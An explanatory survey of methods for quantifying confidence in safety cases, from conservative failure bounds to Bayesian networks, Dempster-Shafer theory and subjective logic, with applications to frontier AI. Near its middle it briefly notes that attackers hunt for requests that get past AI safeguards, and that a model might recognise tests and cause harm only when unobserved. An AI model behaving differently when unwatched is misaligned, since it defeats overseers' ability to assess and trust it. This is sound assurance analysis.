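| 99.99% | 1 in 909 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,901 |

At 99% confidence, developers gain almost nothing by strengthening the claim from a risk of one in 1,000 to one in a million. Barrett and colleagues treat the belief that a deployed AI system is safe as a function of the claim and the confidence in it, but they don't specify the function. The bound specifies it for the worst case.

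Engineers sometimes deal with doubt by claiming less than their evidence seems to support. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that this seemed to happen at Sizewell B, where people who were reasonably confident in a limit of one in 10,000 claimed only one in 1,000 and treated that figure as certain.

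The bound allows this reasoning, but only when confidence is very high. If the total must stay below one in 1,000 (0.001), a claim of one in 10,000 uses up 0.0001 and leaves 0.0009 for doubt. The assessor therefore needs about 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. For a target of one in 100,000, the assessor would need more than 99.999% confidence in an even stronger claim. Bloomfield and colleagues think that real experts are unlikely to express such confidence and that nobody would believe them if they did.

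Doubt raises the chance of failure even without the worst-case assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge the failure probability of a safety function from a European nuclear research project. Three had serious doubts and gave very high figures. The others were about 90% confident that the failure probability was below one in 100, yet their judgements implied an average of about one in 100. This average is the chance of failure on the next demand, and a small chance that the system is very unreliable can raise it well above the figure the experts think most likely.

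### Flaws in scientific risk estimates

Ord and colleagues had the same concern about scientific reports that put the risk of a global catastrophe extremely low. Such a report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Their formula for the overall risk, like the earlier one for confidence in a claim, also counts the case where the argument is unsound:

P(disaster) = P(disaster given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster given an unsound argument) × P(unsound)

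In their example, a report estimates the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. With the same doubt, Bloomfield and colleagues' bound would be one in 1,000, because they assume that a false claim always leads to failure.

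Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often published arguments are flawed. In a large database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about one paper in 16,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Smaller mistakes are more common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

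These figures are only a rough guide to safety cases. Some retractions are for misconduct, and a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion. But journals retract a paper only if someone notices a serious flaw, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher than the retraction rate.

For example, a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American particle accelerator, addressed fears that its collisions could create a hypothetical form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were even one in a million per year, possible errors would add about three in a billion to the annual risk,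 more than the original estimate.

The safety case for the collider had a flaw. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies through natural collisions of the same kind. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the safety case's conclusion still looked right.

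One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also apply their method to their own argument. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% would still raise the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

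The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is the hardest quantity to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought assuming a figure that low would be overly bold without a substantial argument. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Once a reader allows for a flaw, a calculated figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ is no different in practice from one of 10⁻²⁰.

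### How bad could it be if the argument is wrong?

Bloomfield and colleagues' bound is usually too gloomy, because a system can be less safe than its developers claimed without failing every time. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace certain failure with the highest failure probability that the assessor finds credible:

P(failure on the next demand) ≤ confidence × claimed limit + doubt × worst credible failure probability

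If we are 99% confident that a risk is at most one in a billion, and the worst credible risk is one in 1,000, the bound is about one in 100,000. This is far lower than one in a hundred, but still 10,000 times the claimed limit. Strigini (2025) gives a similar example about newly certified airliners. If 90% of new models have at most a one in ten million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one in 100 chance, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000.

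An assessor who uses this formula has to estimate how likely the claim is to be wrong, and how bad the system could be if it is. Limiting the second estimate can greatly reduce the confidence required. For example, an assessor might try to meet the earlier target of one in 1,000 with a claim of one in 10,000. If the assessor is sure that the true figure is at most 100 times the claimed one, the worst case is one in 100, and about 91% confidence in the claim is enough. If the worst case were certain failure, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence.

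Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option but warn that it is harder to defend. Some carefully developed systems have turned out to be very unreliable. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) cite early Space Shuttle software that had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5, which was certain to destroy the rocket. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims in their industry have been wrong, and by how much. No such record exists for the most serious harms from frontier AI.

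Developers can also prepare a fallback claim. Suppose an assessor has 99% confidence in a limit of one in a million and, if that claim is false, 99% confidence in a limit of one in 1,000. Even if the system is certain to fail when both claims are false, the fallback improves the bound from about one in 100 to about one in 9,000. The fallback needs evidence that would still hold if the main claim were false, so it works much like a second leg of the argument.

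### Winning confidence back through use

A system that always fails would fail on its first use, so a single success rules out the worst case in Bloomfield and colleagues' bound. Further successes make other high failure probabilities less likely. Conservative Bayesian inference calculates how much these successes help without requiring a full set of prior beliefs. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as 99% confidence in one limit on the failure probability. Many distributions of belief fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the worst result after the observed successes.

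The table shows the worst-case chance of failure on the next use for three sets of prior beliefs. The figures are rounded from Bishop and colleagues (2011).

| Uses without failure | 90% sure the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000 | 99% sure of the same limit | 90% sure the system never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 270 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2,600 |
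| 1,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

If the assessor gives only a limit of one in 2,000 on the probability of failure, no amount of successful use can take the bound below it. The assessor has expressed no belief about lower probabilities, so the method assumes that even a good system only just meets the limit. This restriction does not apply if the assessor thinks the system may never fail.

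To derive the bound for a system that may never fail, let t be the assessor's prior probability that it never fails. Otherwise, it fails on each use with some unknown probability q. If t is 90%, then among 10,000 systems that match the assessor's beliefs, 9,000 never fail and 1,000 have faults.

1. If q is close to 1, nearly all the faulty systems fail early. Those that have survived 1,000 uses are almost certainly free of faults.
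2. If q is one in a billion, nearly all the faulty systems survive, but they hardly ever fail afterwards.
3. The greatest danger lies in between. If q is one in 1,001, about 368 of the faulty systems survive 1,000 uses, and each has a one in 1,001 chance of failing on the next. That makes about 0.37 expected failures among the 9,368 surviving systems, or 3.9 in 100,000.

In general, the chance that a faulty system survives n uses is (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of failure on the next use is:

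(1 − t) × q × (1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [t + (1 − t) × (1 − q)ⁿ]

The bottom line of this fraction is at least t, so replacing it with t can only raise the result. The chance of failure is therefore at most (1 − t)/t times q(1 − q)ⁿ. Calculus shows that q(1 − q)ⁿ is largest when q = 1/(n + 1), which gives:

P(failure on the next use) ≤ (1 − t)/t × 1/(n + 1) × (n/(n + 1))ⁿ

For t = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the bound is 4.1 in 100,000, slightly above the 3.9 from counting because the denominator is simplified. The bound holds even if the assessor is unsure of q, because an average of q(1 − q)ⁿ over many values of q cannot exceed its maximum. For large n, the last factor is about 0.37, so doubling the number of successful uses roughly halves the bound.

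Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that a prior that looks pessimistic can give optimistic results. For example, if we assume that any faulty system would fail half the time, 20 successes would make faults seem almost impossible. An ordinary prior can also be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start with a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely. Under this prior, a system needs 4,602 demands without failure to have a 99% chance of succeeding on the next 46. When they keep only the probabilities this prior assigns to three ranges of failure probability, and assume the worst within each range, the requirement rises to 46,861 demands.

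### What the successes can support

The value of t has to come from evidence about how the developers built and checked the system. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using the record of similar products from the same organisation, or data on how many faults its checks usually catch. A safety case could be another source, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining subjective confidence in a case with failure-free testing or early use. Confidence that a risk is merely low is not enough to set t, but for AI, an inability argument may be the closest equivalent to a claim that a system never fails, because a model that cannot cause a harm will not cause it however often people use it.

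A single failure removes this support, because it proves that the system can fail. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength of the method. When a product thought to be free of design faults fails, engineers normally withdraw it, look for the fault and reassess the product.

Past success is also weaker evidence about a long future than about the next use. Bishop and colleagues (2022) apply the method to the gradual introduction of self-driving vehicles. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a fleet will have no accident caused by its design over as many miles as it has already driven. The regulator needs 82% prior confidence that the design has no dangerous faults. Covering five times as many miles requires 92% prior confidence, and covering 100 times as many requires about 95%, so the miles already driven add almost nothing. A growing fleet also covers those future miles sooner.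 If vehicles join at a constant rate, the fleet will drive five times its past mileage in only about one and a half times as long as it has been running. A popular AI model can go from a small trial to millions of users much faster than a car maker can build cars.

### Conditions that AI systems strain

The calculation treats every use as a fair test with the same chance of failure, and assumes that someone would notice a failure. Protection systems in nuclear plants come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but frontier AI models often do not.

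People keep finding new tasks for a general-purpose model, so last month's uses may not represent next month's. Most uses may also give the model no opportunity to cause the harm in question. If only one conversation in 10,000 comes from someone seeking help with a weapon, ten million conversations contain about 1,000 relevant tests. Uses also aren't independent when one person makes many similar requests. Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the results.

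Operating experience in one setting can provide some evidence of safety in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, but 1,000 winter driving scenarios without failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 in summer.

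The summer calculation assumes that the car stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to its software for future work. AI developers, however, often retrain a model or replace it with a more capable one. An assessor could carry over some of the old evidence if the new model were probably no more dangerous, but that assumption is hard to justify when the change is meant to make the model more capable. Greater capability could make the claim in an inability argument false.

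People who want to misuse an AI model search for requests that get past its safeguards, whereas the demands on a reactor's protection system are not chosen to defeat it. Once one person finds a method that works, others can copy it, and the chance of failure may jump from nearly zero to nearly one. A thousand failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that the next will fail. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some people have cited attackers' intentions to argue against putting probabilities on security at all. They compare this to early resistance to probabilities for software failure. An assessor can still have a degree of belief that an attack will succeed, but cannot get it from a formula that treats q as fixed.

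Using the system provides evidence only by exposing people to the risk, so the first failure must be one that people can survive. When t is 90%, the worst case is a 10% chance that the system will eventually fail. A gradual rollout can limit the harm if a failure means one car crash, but it offers much less protection if the first failure could kill thousands of people.

The evidence also accumulates too slowly to rule out rare disasters. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year. Under the formula, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system could never cause such an event would need about 400,000 years of operation without one to meet that limit. Smaller and more frequent accidents could provide evidence sooner, and Ord and colleagues recommend checking any predictions an estimate makes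 about them. But the assessor would also need reasons to think that the causes of small accidents are a guide to the causes of large ones.

The 2011 calculation by Bishop and colleagues assumes that every failure is detected. But the harm from an AI model's answer may appear months later and far from the conversation, or never come to light. If monitoring catches only one failure in ten, the same calculation gives a bound ten times as high, so 1,000 apparently successful uses support a bound of about 4 in 10,000.

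Records that are accurate but lack detail can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides when a self-driving car must intervene. Some logs record that the software failed, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. The paper finds that such logs could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors tried to use them cautiously.

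**Behaviour that does not depend on being observed.** Unlike a valve, an AI model may be able to recognise a test or tell when people are monitoring it. If a dangerous model would cause harm only when nobody could detect it, it would pass every observed use just as a safe model would, so those successes could not help an assessor tell the two apart. With t at 90%, the worst-case chance of harm on the next unobserved use would still be one in ten after 1,000 clean uses.

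## What do Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic add?

The calculations so far give each claim a single probability and combine them with a short formula. Researchers have also borrowed richer methods from statistics and computer science. Bayesian networks represent how claims depend on one another. Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence for it. A newer method, Certus, uses words instead of numbers.

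One step from the hospital pump's safety case is enough to compare these methods. The claim is that the pump will stop before it delivers a dangerous overdose. An assessor has 90% confidence that the sensor will detect excess flow and 80% confidence that the motor will stop when the sensor signals. Both must be true for the claim to hold, but the pump might still react too slowly, so the assessor has 95% confidence in the inference from these two to the claim. If all three judgments are independent, the product rule gives 68.4% confidence in the claim.

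### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network shows dependences as arrows between nodes, with a table of probabilities for each node. The table for the pump claim has one row for every combination of its two subclaims:

| Sensor detects excess flow | Motor stops on signal | Chance of this combination | Chance that the pump then stops in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 72% | 95% |
| Yes | No | 18% | 0% |
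| No | Yes | 8% | 0% |
| No | No | 2% | 0% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives 68.4% again, because the third column assumes that the subclaims are independent.

Suppose instead that the sensor and the motor share a power supply, which the assessor is 90% sure is reliable. The assessor adds a node for the power supply, with arrows to both subclaims. If the supply is reliable, confidence in the subclaims is 95% and 85%. If it is not, confidence is 45% and 35%. Overall confidence in the subclaims is still 90% and 80%, but the chance that both are true rises from 72% to 74.25%, and confidence in the claim rises to 70.5%. This change is small, and the node is more useful for working out the effect of news about the power supply. If the supply proved unreliable, confidence in the claim would fall to 15%.

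The tables soon become unmanageable, since a claim with ten subclaims needs 1,024 rows. A method that Hobbs and Lloyd published in 2012 fills in the table from a few parameters. Diemert and Weber describe its inputs, and Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the formulas. If the claim needs all its subclaims, the assessor uses a "noisy-AND":

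P(claim) = (1 − k) × [1 − v₁(1 − x₁)] × [1 − v₂(1 − x₂)] × …

Here x₁ is confidence in the first subclaim. The link weight v₁ is the fraction by which confidence in the claim drops if that subclaim alone is false. The leakage k is the doubt that remains even if every subclaim is true. For the pump, k is 5% and both weights are 1, so confidence in the claim is 68.4%. If a backup valve prevented half the overdoses that would otherwise occur when the motor fails to stop, the motor's weight would be 0.5 and confidence would be about 77%.

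If any one subclaim is enough, the assessor uses a "noisy-OR", in which k is the chance that the claim is true without support from any subclaim:

P(claim) = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − v₁x₁) × (1 − v₂x₂) × …

If the pump's two subclaims were alternatives, with link weights of 0.95 and no leakage, this would give 96.5%.

The weights help show which further work would raise confidence most. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, engineers support the claim that an algorithm is correct with tests and a mathematical proof. They are 90% sure that the tests were properly run and recorded, but give them a weight of only 0.17 because no amount of testing could cover every state of the algorithm. The proof has a weight of 1, but nobody has checked it yet, so confidence in it is 50%. Combining the two with the noisy-OR gives 58% confidence in the claim. Certainty that the tests were properly run and recorded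 would add less than one percentage point, while raising confidence in the proof to 90% would bring the total to about 92%.

### A dependence missing from the argument tree

Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian network for software testing, similar to Littlewood and Wright's, to show that an assessor who looks only at the argument can miss dependencies between its subclaims. The argument tree lists a correct specification, a correct test oracle and successful tests as separate subclaims. The network has arrows from the specification to both the program and the oracle, because developers derive both from it.

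In their figures, the specification has a 99% chance of being right. If it is right, the program has a 99% chance of being correct, and the oracle is very likely to be correct too. If it is wrong, the program has a 50% chance of being correct, and the oracle has almost no chance. A faulty program has only a 5% chance of passing tests judged by a correct oracle. Yet its overall chance of passing, calculated with the network, is 33%.

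The shared specification explains the difference. In the network, the oracle is wrong about 3% of the time overall but 35% of the time when the program is faulty, because a wrong specification tends to make both wrong. An assessor who treated the program and the oracle as independent would estimate the chance of accepting a faulty program at about 8%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then add a condition that the developers may start testing only if the specification is judged testable, meaning that tests based on it are likely to reveal whether it is correct. A correct specification has a 95% chance of being judged testable, and an incorrect one has a 20% chance. Among faulty programs that reach testing, the share with a bad oracle falls from 35% to 10%, and the chance of accepting a faulty program falls from 33% to 13%. The chance of accepting a correct program rises slightly, from 98.5% to 99.5%.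 In the argument tree, support for the oracle raises confidence in the top claim from 96% to 98%, but the tree doesn't show how much the risk of accepting a faulty program has changed.

The published results of 33% and 13% do not quite match the paper's table, which gives a faulty program a 30% chance of passing when the oracle is bad. With that value, the condition would cut the chance of accepting a faulty program from 14% to 8%. The published results require a value of about 86%. The condition reduces the chance considerably with either value. Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked the probabilities "from the air" to illustrate the relationships.

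### Networks generated from the argument

Drawing such a network takes time and an understanding of the system, so some researchers generate networks automatically from the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby object to this. In a method by Denney, Pai and Habli, for example, the network has an arrow from each claim to its parent but none between the subclaims. For the pump, such a network would leave out the power supply and give 68.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the method has the complexity of a Bayesian network without its chief merit. They recommend their simpler rules for most steps, and a hand-drawn network where subclaims have complex dependencies.

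The objection applies to any method that uses only the argument, because the argument doesn't contain the missing links. Some of them are in other records. Hobbs and colleagues began their work after engineers discovered that a piece of test equipment used for an already issued safety case had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, in many branches of the argument. Their remedy is to label each item of evidence with details such as who produced it, with what equipment, and who approved it.

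They tried this on an example safety case for a train control system, with 42 items of evidence. Their program detected that one engineer had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after it was submitted. The same engineer had approved almost all the other verification reports, and casting doubt on all those approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 68%. Labels like these can reveal shared people and tools, but someone who understands the testing process still has to point out that a wrong specification is likely to produce a wrong oracle.

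### Dempster-Shafer theory

If confidence that the motor will stop is 80%, probability theory puts the chance that it will not at 20%, whether the assessor has seen the motor fail in some tests or has seen very few tests. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, note that Dempster-Shafer theory is often used because probability does not distinguish a lack of knowledge from randomness in the world.

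In Dempster-Shafer theory, the assessor divides a "mass" of 100% among three options: the claim is true, the claim is false, or the evidence does not settle it. Belief in the claim is the mass on "true". Plausibility is 100% minus the mass on "false", so it also includes the undecided mass. Belief and plausibility are the lower and upper bounds on the support the claim could have.

*Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) applies Dempster-Shafer theory to safety arguments. For each leaf, an expert chooses one of five decisions, from rejecting the claim to accepting it, and one of five levels of confidence in that decision. The method converts these choices into masses. For each step, the expert also judges direct rules, which cover what follows if the subclaims are true, and reverse rules, which cover what follows if they are false.

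The pump step needs only one rule of each kind. The direct rule is that if the sensor detects the excess flow and the motor stops, the pump stops in time. It has a mass of 95%, with 5% undecided. The reverse rule is that if either part fails, the pump does not stop in time, and it is certain. Suppose the sensor subclaim has 90% of its mass on "true" and 10% undecided. The motor subclaim has 80% on "true", 5% on "false" because of a few failed tests, and 15% undecided. If the sources are independent, the calculation is:

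1. Belief in the claim requires both subclaims and the direct rule, which gives 90% × 80% × 95%, or 68.4%.
2. Disbelief requires evidence that at least one subclaim is false. Only the motor has any, so disbelief is 5%.
3. The remaining 26.6% is undecided, so plausibility is 68.4% + 26.6%, or 95%.

The table repeats the calculation for two other assessors, who have the same belief in the subclaims but different reasons for doubt.

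| Reason for doubting the subclaims | Belief | Disbelief | Undecided | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a lack of evidence | 68.4% | 0% | 31.6% | 100% |
| A few failed motor tests, otherwise a lack of evidence | 68.4% | 5% | 26.6% | 95% |
| Only evidence against them | 68.4% | 28% | 3.6% | 72% |

A single probability of 68.4% would not distinguish these cases. The developers need more evidence in the first case and probably need to change the pump in the last.

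Belief still erodes as quickly as under the product rule. But if no subclaim carries any disbelief, plausibility stays at 100%, so a reader can see that the shortfall in belief comes entirely from missing support and not from signs of danger.

The theory also combines evidence from separate sources about the same claim, using Dempster's rule. The rule multiplies the sources' masses, discards contradictory combinations, and rescales the rest to 100%. Suppose a test report puts 90% on "true" and a review puts 80% on "false", with the rest undecided in both. The contradictory combinations make up 72%. After rescaling the other 28%, belief is 64%, disbelief 29% and undecided mass only 7%. Someone who saw only these results would not know how sharply the sources disagreed. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that there is no settled way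 to apply the theory.

Bloomfield and Rushby also think the theory is better suited to weighing evidence than to the reasoning above it. In their approach, reviewers resolve any evidence against a claim before calculating, so there should be little disbelief left to represent. But the undecided mass remains, and a subclaim that reviewers accept after three tests can pass the same logical check as one they accept after 3,000.

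### Subjective logic

Subjective logic represents the difference between three tests and 3,000 directly. An opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 100%, and a base rate, the probability that the assessor would use with no evidence at all. The base rate is often 50%. After r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

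disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

expected probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

In subjective logic, eight successful tests of the pump's sensor, with no failures, give 80% belief, 20% uncertainty and an expected probability of 90%. A longer series with 89 successes and 9 failures gives the same expected probability, but with 89% belief, 9% disbelief and 2% uncertainty. Ordinary probability can also represent this difference in uncertainty by using a distribution of possible success rates, and each opinion in subjective logic corresponds to one such distribution. Subjective logic mainly adds convenient rules for combining opinions.

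Herd and colleagues use these rules in two stages. First, they combine the opinions about the subclaims. If the claim needs both, the subclaims are independent and the base rates are 50%, the standard rule is:

belief in both = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) ÷ 3

disbelief in both = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

With the same starting values as in the Dempster-Shafer example, belief in both pump subclaims is 79.2%, disbelief is 5% and uncertainty is 15.8%.

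Second, they deduce an opinion about the conclusion from two conditional opinions, one for when the subclaims hold and one for when they do not. In their example, they set the first to 95% belief and 5% uncertainty, and the second to complete disbelief. With those values, this stage multiplies belief by 95% and leaves disbelief unchanged. For the pump, this gives 75.2% belief, 5% disbelief and 19.8% uncertainty.

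Belief is higher than the 68.4% from Dempster-Shafer theory because the multiplication rule moves some of the undecided mass into belief, in a proportion that depends on the base rates. Assessors also have to specify whether "90%" means belief or expected probability, because a subclaim with 90% belief and 10% uncertainty has an expected probability of 95%. If the 90% and 80% are expected probabilities, the expected probability that both subclaims are true is their product, 72%.

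Herd and colleagues' example has seven claims in three layers. Even with complete belief in every item of evidence, belief in the top claim is 86%, because each inference leaves 5% uncertainty.

When several sources support the same claim, subjective logic can combine them by cumulative fusion, which adds up their observations. Eight successes from one source and three from another give expected probabilities of 90% and 80% separately, and 92% together. Multiplying the two doubts, 10% and 20%, would leave a doubt of 2%, or 98% confidence. Fusion gives a lower figure because it counts the second source as three more observations of the same kind and adds no weight for a different method. Subjective logic also offers averaging fusion for sources that are not independent.

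Herd and colleagues also handle assumptions explicitly. An assessor can keep an assumption attached to a claim, as in "safe if the operators are trained", and carry it up the argument. Alternatively, the assessor can include the doubt about the assumption in the calculation once, then mark the assumption as used so that nobody counts the same doubt again higher up.

### Updating confidence during use

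*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes a way to continuously revise confidence in a safety case after release. Its example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks, running in a driving simulator. In tests before release, the software detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives 95.6% belief that it performs well enough, 4.3% disbelief and almost no uncertainty. The researchers then add some uncertainty because the test images may not be representative.

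A monitor then checks the software in groups of ten video frames. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half the nearby cones. After each group, the method fuses the new observations with the old opinion. If there were violations, it then moves some belief directly to disbelief, and moves more if there were many.

The researchers acknowledge that this second adjustment departs from Bayesian updating. They want a violation to have an immediate effect. If the method only added up observations, five violations in ten frames would lower belief from 95.6% to 95.4%, because the pre-release test results would far outweigh them. With the extra penalty, belief drops at once and recovers slowly. The result can work well as an alarm, but it is no longer a straightforward estimate of the probability that the claim is true.

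The method also assumes that the groups of frames are independent, although a cone hidden behind a lorry may stay hidden from one group to the next. The simulator provides the position of every cone, whereas a real vehicle would need another way to detect the cones it had missed.

### Words instead of numbers

Numerical confidence can mislead people who do not know how to read it. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) gives the example of someone who takes 93% confidence in a claim to mean a 7% chance of system failure. Their method, also called Certus, lets assessors use levels such as "low", "high" and "very high" instead. Each level is a fuzzy set, so a value can belong to it partly. In one illustration, confidence from 60% to 80% is fully "high", and values up to ten points outside that range are partly "high". The first version of the method had seven levels, and the current one has nine.

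For each step, the assessor writes a rule that others can read. The rule for the pump might be that if both subclaims are at least "high", the claim is "high", and otherwise the claim takes the lower of the two levels. With the sensor at "very high" and the motor at "high", the claim is "high". The rule never allows "very high", because of the doubt about the pump's reaction time. Certus also has ready-made rules, such as taking the lowest level among the subclaims or roughly their average. Both of these give "high" here.

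If a conclusion takes the lowest confidence level among its subclaims, confidence doesn't erode, and 20 subclaims at "high" still give "high". This is accurate only if the subclaims nearly always fail together. If 20 independent subclaims each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1%. An assessor who wrote a stricter rule would have to decide how many "high" subclaims make a "medium" conclusion, which requires the arithmetic the words were meant to replace. Translating between words and numbers is also a matter of choice. In Diemert and Weber's worked example, 60% becomes "medium", although it is fully "high" in their illustration.

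In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) use only three labels for claims: true, false and uncertain. A claim is uncertain unless strong evidence shows that it is true or false, or the developers can control it as an assumption. In the pump step, doubt about the inference would make the claim uncertain, whatever labels the subclaims had. Hafver and colleagues think nobody should accept an argument with any uncertainty left in it. They mention a numerical version that treats a failed inference as a 50% chance that the claim is true, which would give 70.9% for the pump claim. However, they warn that such figures suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

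### How much work each method takes

Diemert and Weber estimated the time needed to apply three of these methods to a safety case with about 350 nodes. Their average-case estimate assumes that software supplies sensible defaults for most steps, while their worst-case estimate assumes that the assessor makes every decision by hand.

| Method | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case | Decisions, worst case | Hours, worst case |
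|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 | 270 |
| Bayesian network (Hobbs and Lloyd) | 480 | 14 | 971 | 18 |
| Dempster-Shafer (Idmessaoud and colleagues) | 735 | 26 | 1,716 | 34 |

In the worst case, an assessor using Certus would have to write out every combination of the nine levels, which is 81 combinations for a step with two subclaims.

The hours depend on assumptions that Diemert and Weber chose by intuition: each judgement about a leaf takes five minutes, each decision about a step takes 30 seconds, and one step in five needs more than the defaults. With about 130 leaves, judging the evidence takes 11 of the 13 or 14 hours that Certus and the Bayesian network require. An assessor using the product rule would need those 11 hours too.

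Dempster-Shafer theory takes longer mainly because each leaf requires two judgements, a decision and a level of confidence in it, and the estimate assumes five minutes for each judgement. If the second judgement took 30 seconds, the total would fall from 26 hours to about 16. Five minutes may also be far too short for a difficult leaf. Diemert and Weber call the estimates rough illustrations. They also developed Certus, and Diemert works for a company that sells software for managing safety cases.

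The estimate for Bayesian networks covers only networks that follow the argument tree, and includes no time for finding links between branches. It also relies on a default that divides the link weights equally among the subclaims. For the pump, each weight would be 0.5, and with 5% leakage the noisy-AND would give 81% confidence. That can't be right for a claim that needs both subclaims, because confidence in the motor is only 80%.

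## Can the resulting numbers be trusted?

An assessor can spot an impossible result, such as 81% confidence in the pump claim, in a step with two subclaims, but not in a case with hundreds of nodes, so the method has to be reliable. In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) looked for evidence that any such method was reliable.

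### Twelve methods and very little testing

Graydon and Holloway found twelve methods in fifteen papers. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each paper's worked example, then altered it to see whether the method still gave a sensible answer. Where they could, they kept the original weights and rules, so that nobody could blame a bad result on settings they had chosen.

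Nine of the twelve methods gave implausible results. The other three were not tested, because two of the papers had no reproducible example and the example in the third was a poor basis for variants.

Some of the failures were specific to one method. A questionnaire for judging a list of hazards asked whether different people had written and checked it, and whether there was information on their competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent could earn top marks, because the questionnaire asked only whether this information existed. Another method assessed how often failures happen separately from how severe they are, so it could not distinguish a system whose most frequent failure was trivial from one whose most frequent failure was catastrophic.

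Most of the papers supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Only two methods were tested empirically. In one test, 31 master's students rated the strength of argument steps on a verbal scale. When students rated the same step twice, their two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a category, and their answers differed from the method's by about as much. This is encouraging, but the experimenters had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters, and the students may have been wrong. In the other test, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a method. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but they could not have known this from a presentation.

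Graydon and Holloway found no controlled trial of whether typical analysts get accurate results, and no study comparing past confidence figures with later accidents. They also found no paper that measured the effort of applying a method to a full-sized case. One method needed nine probabilities and a table for every step of the argument. Few papers explained how much confidence would justify putting a system into service, so a reader could not tell whether 80% was ample or far too low.

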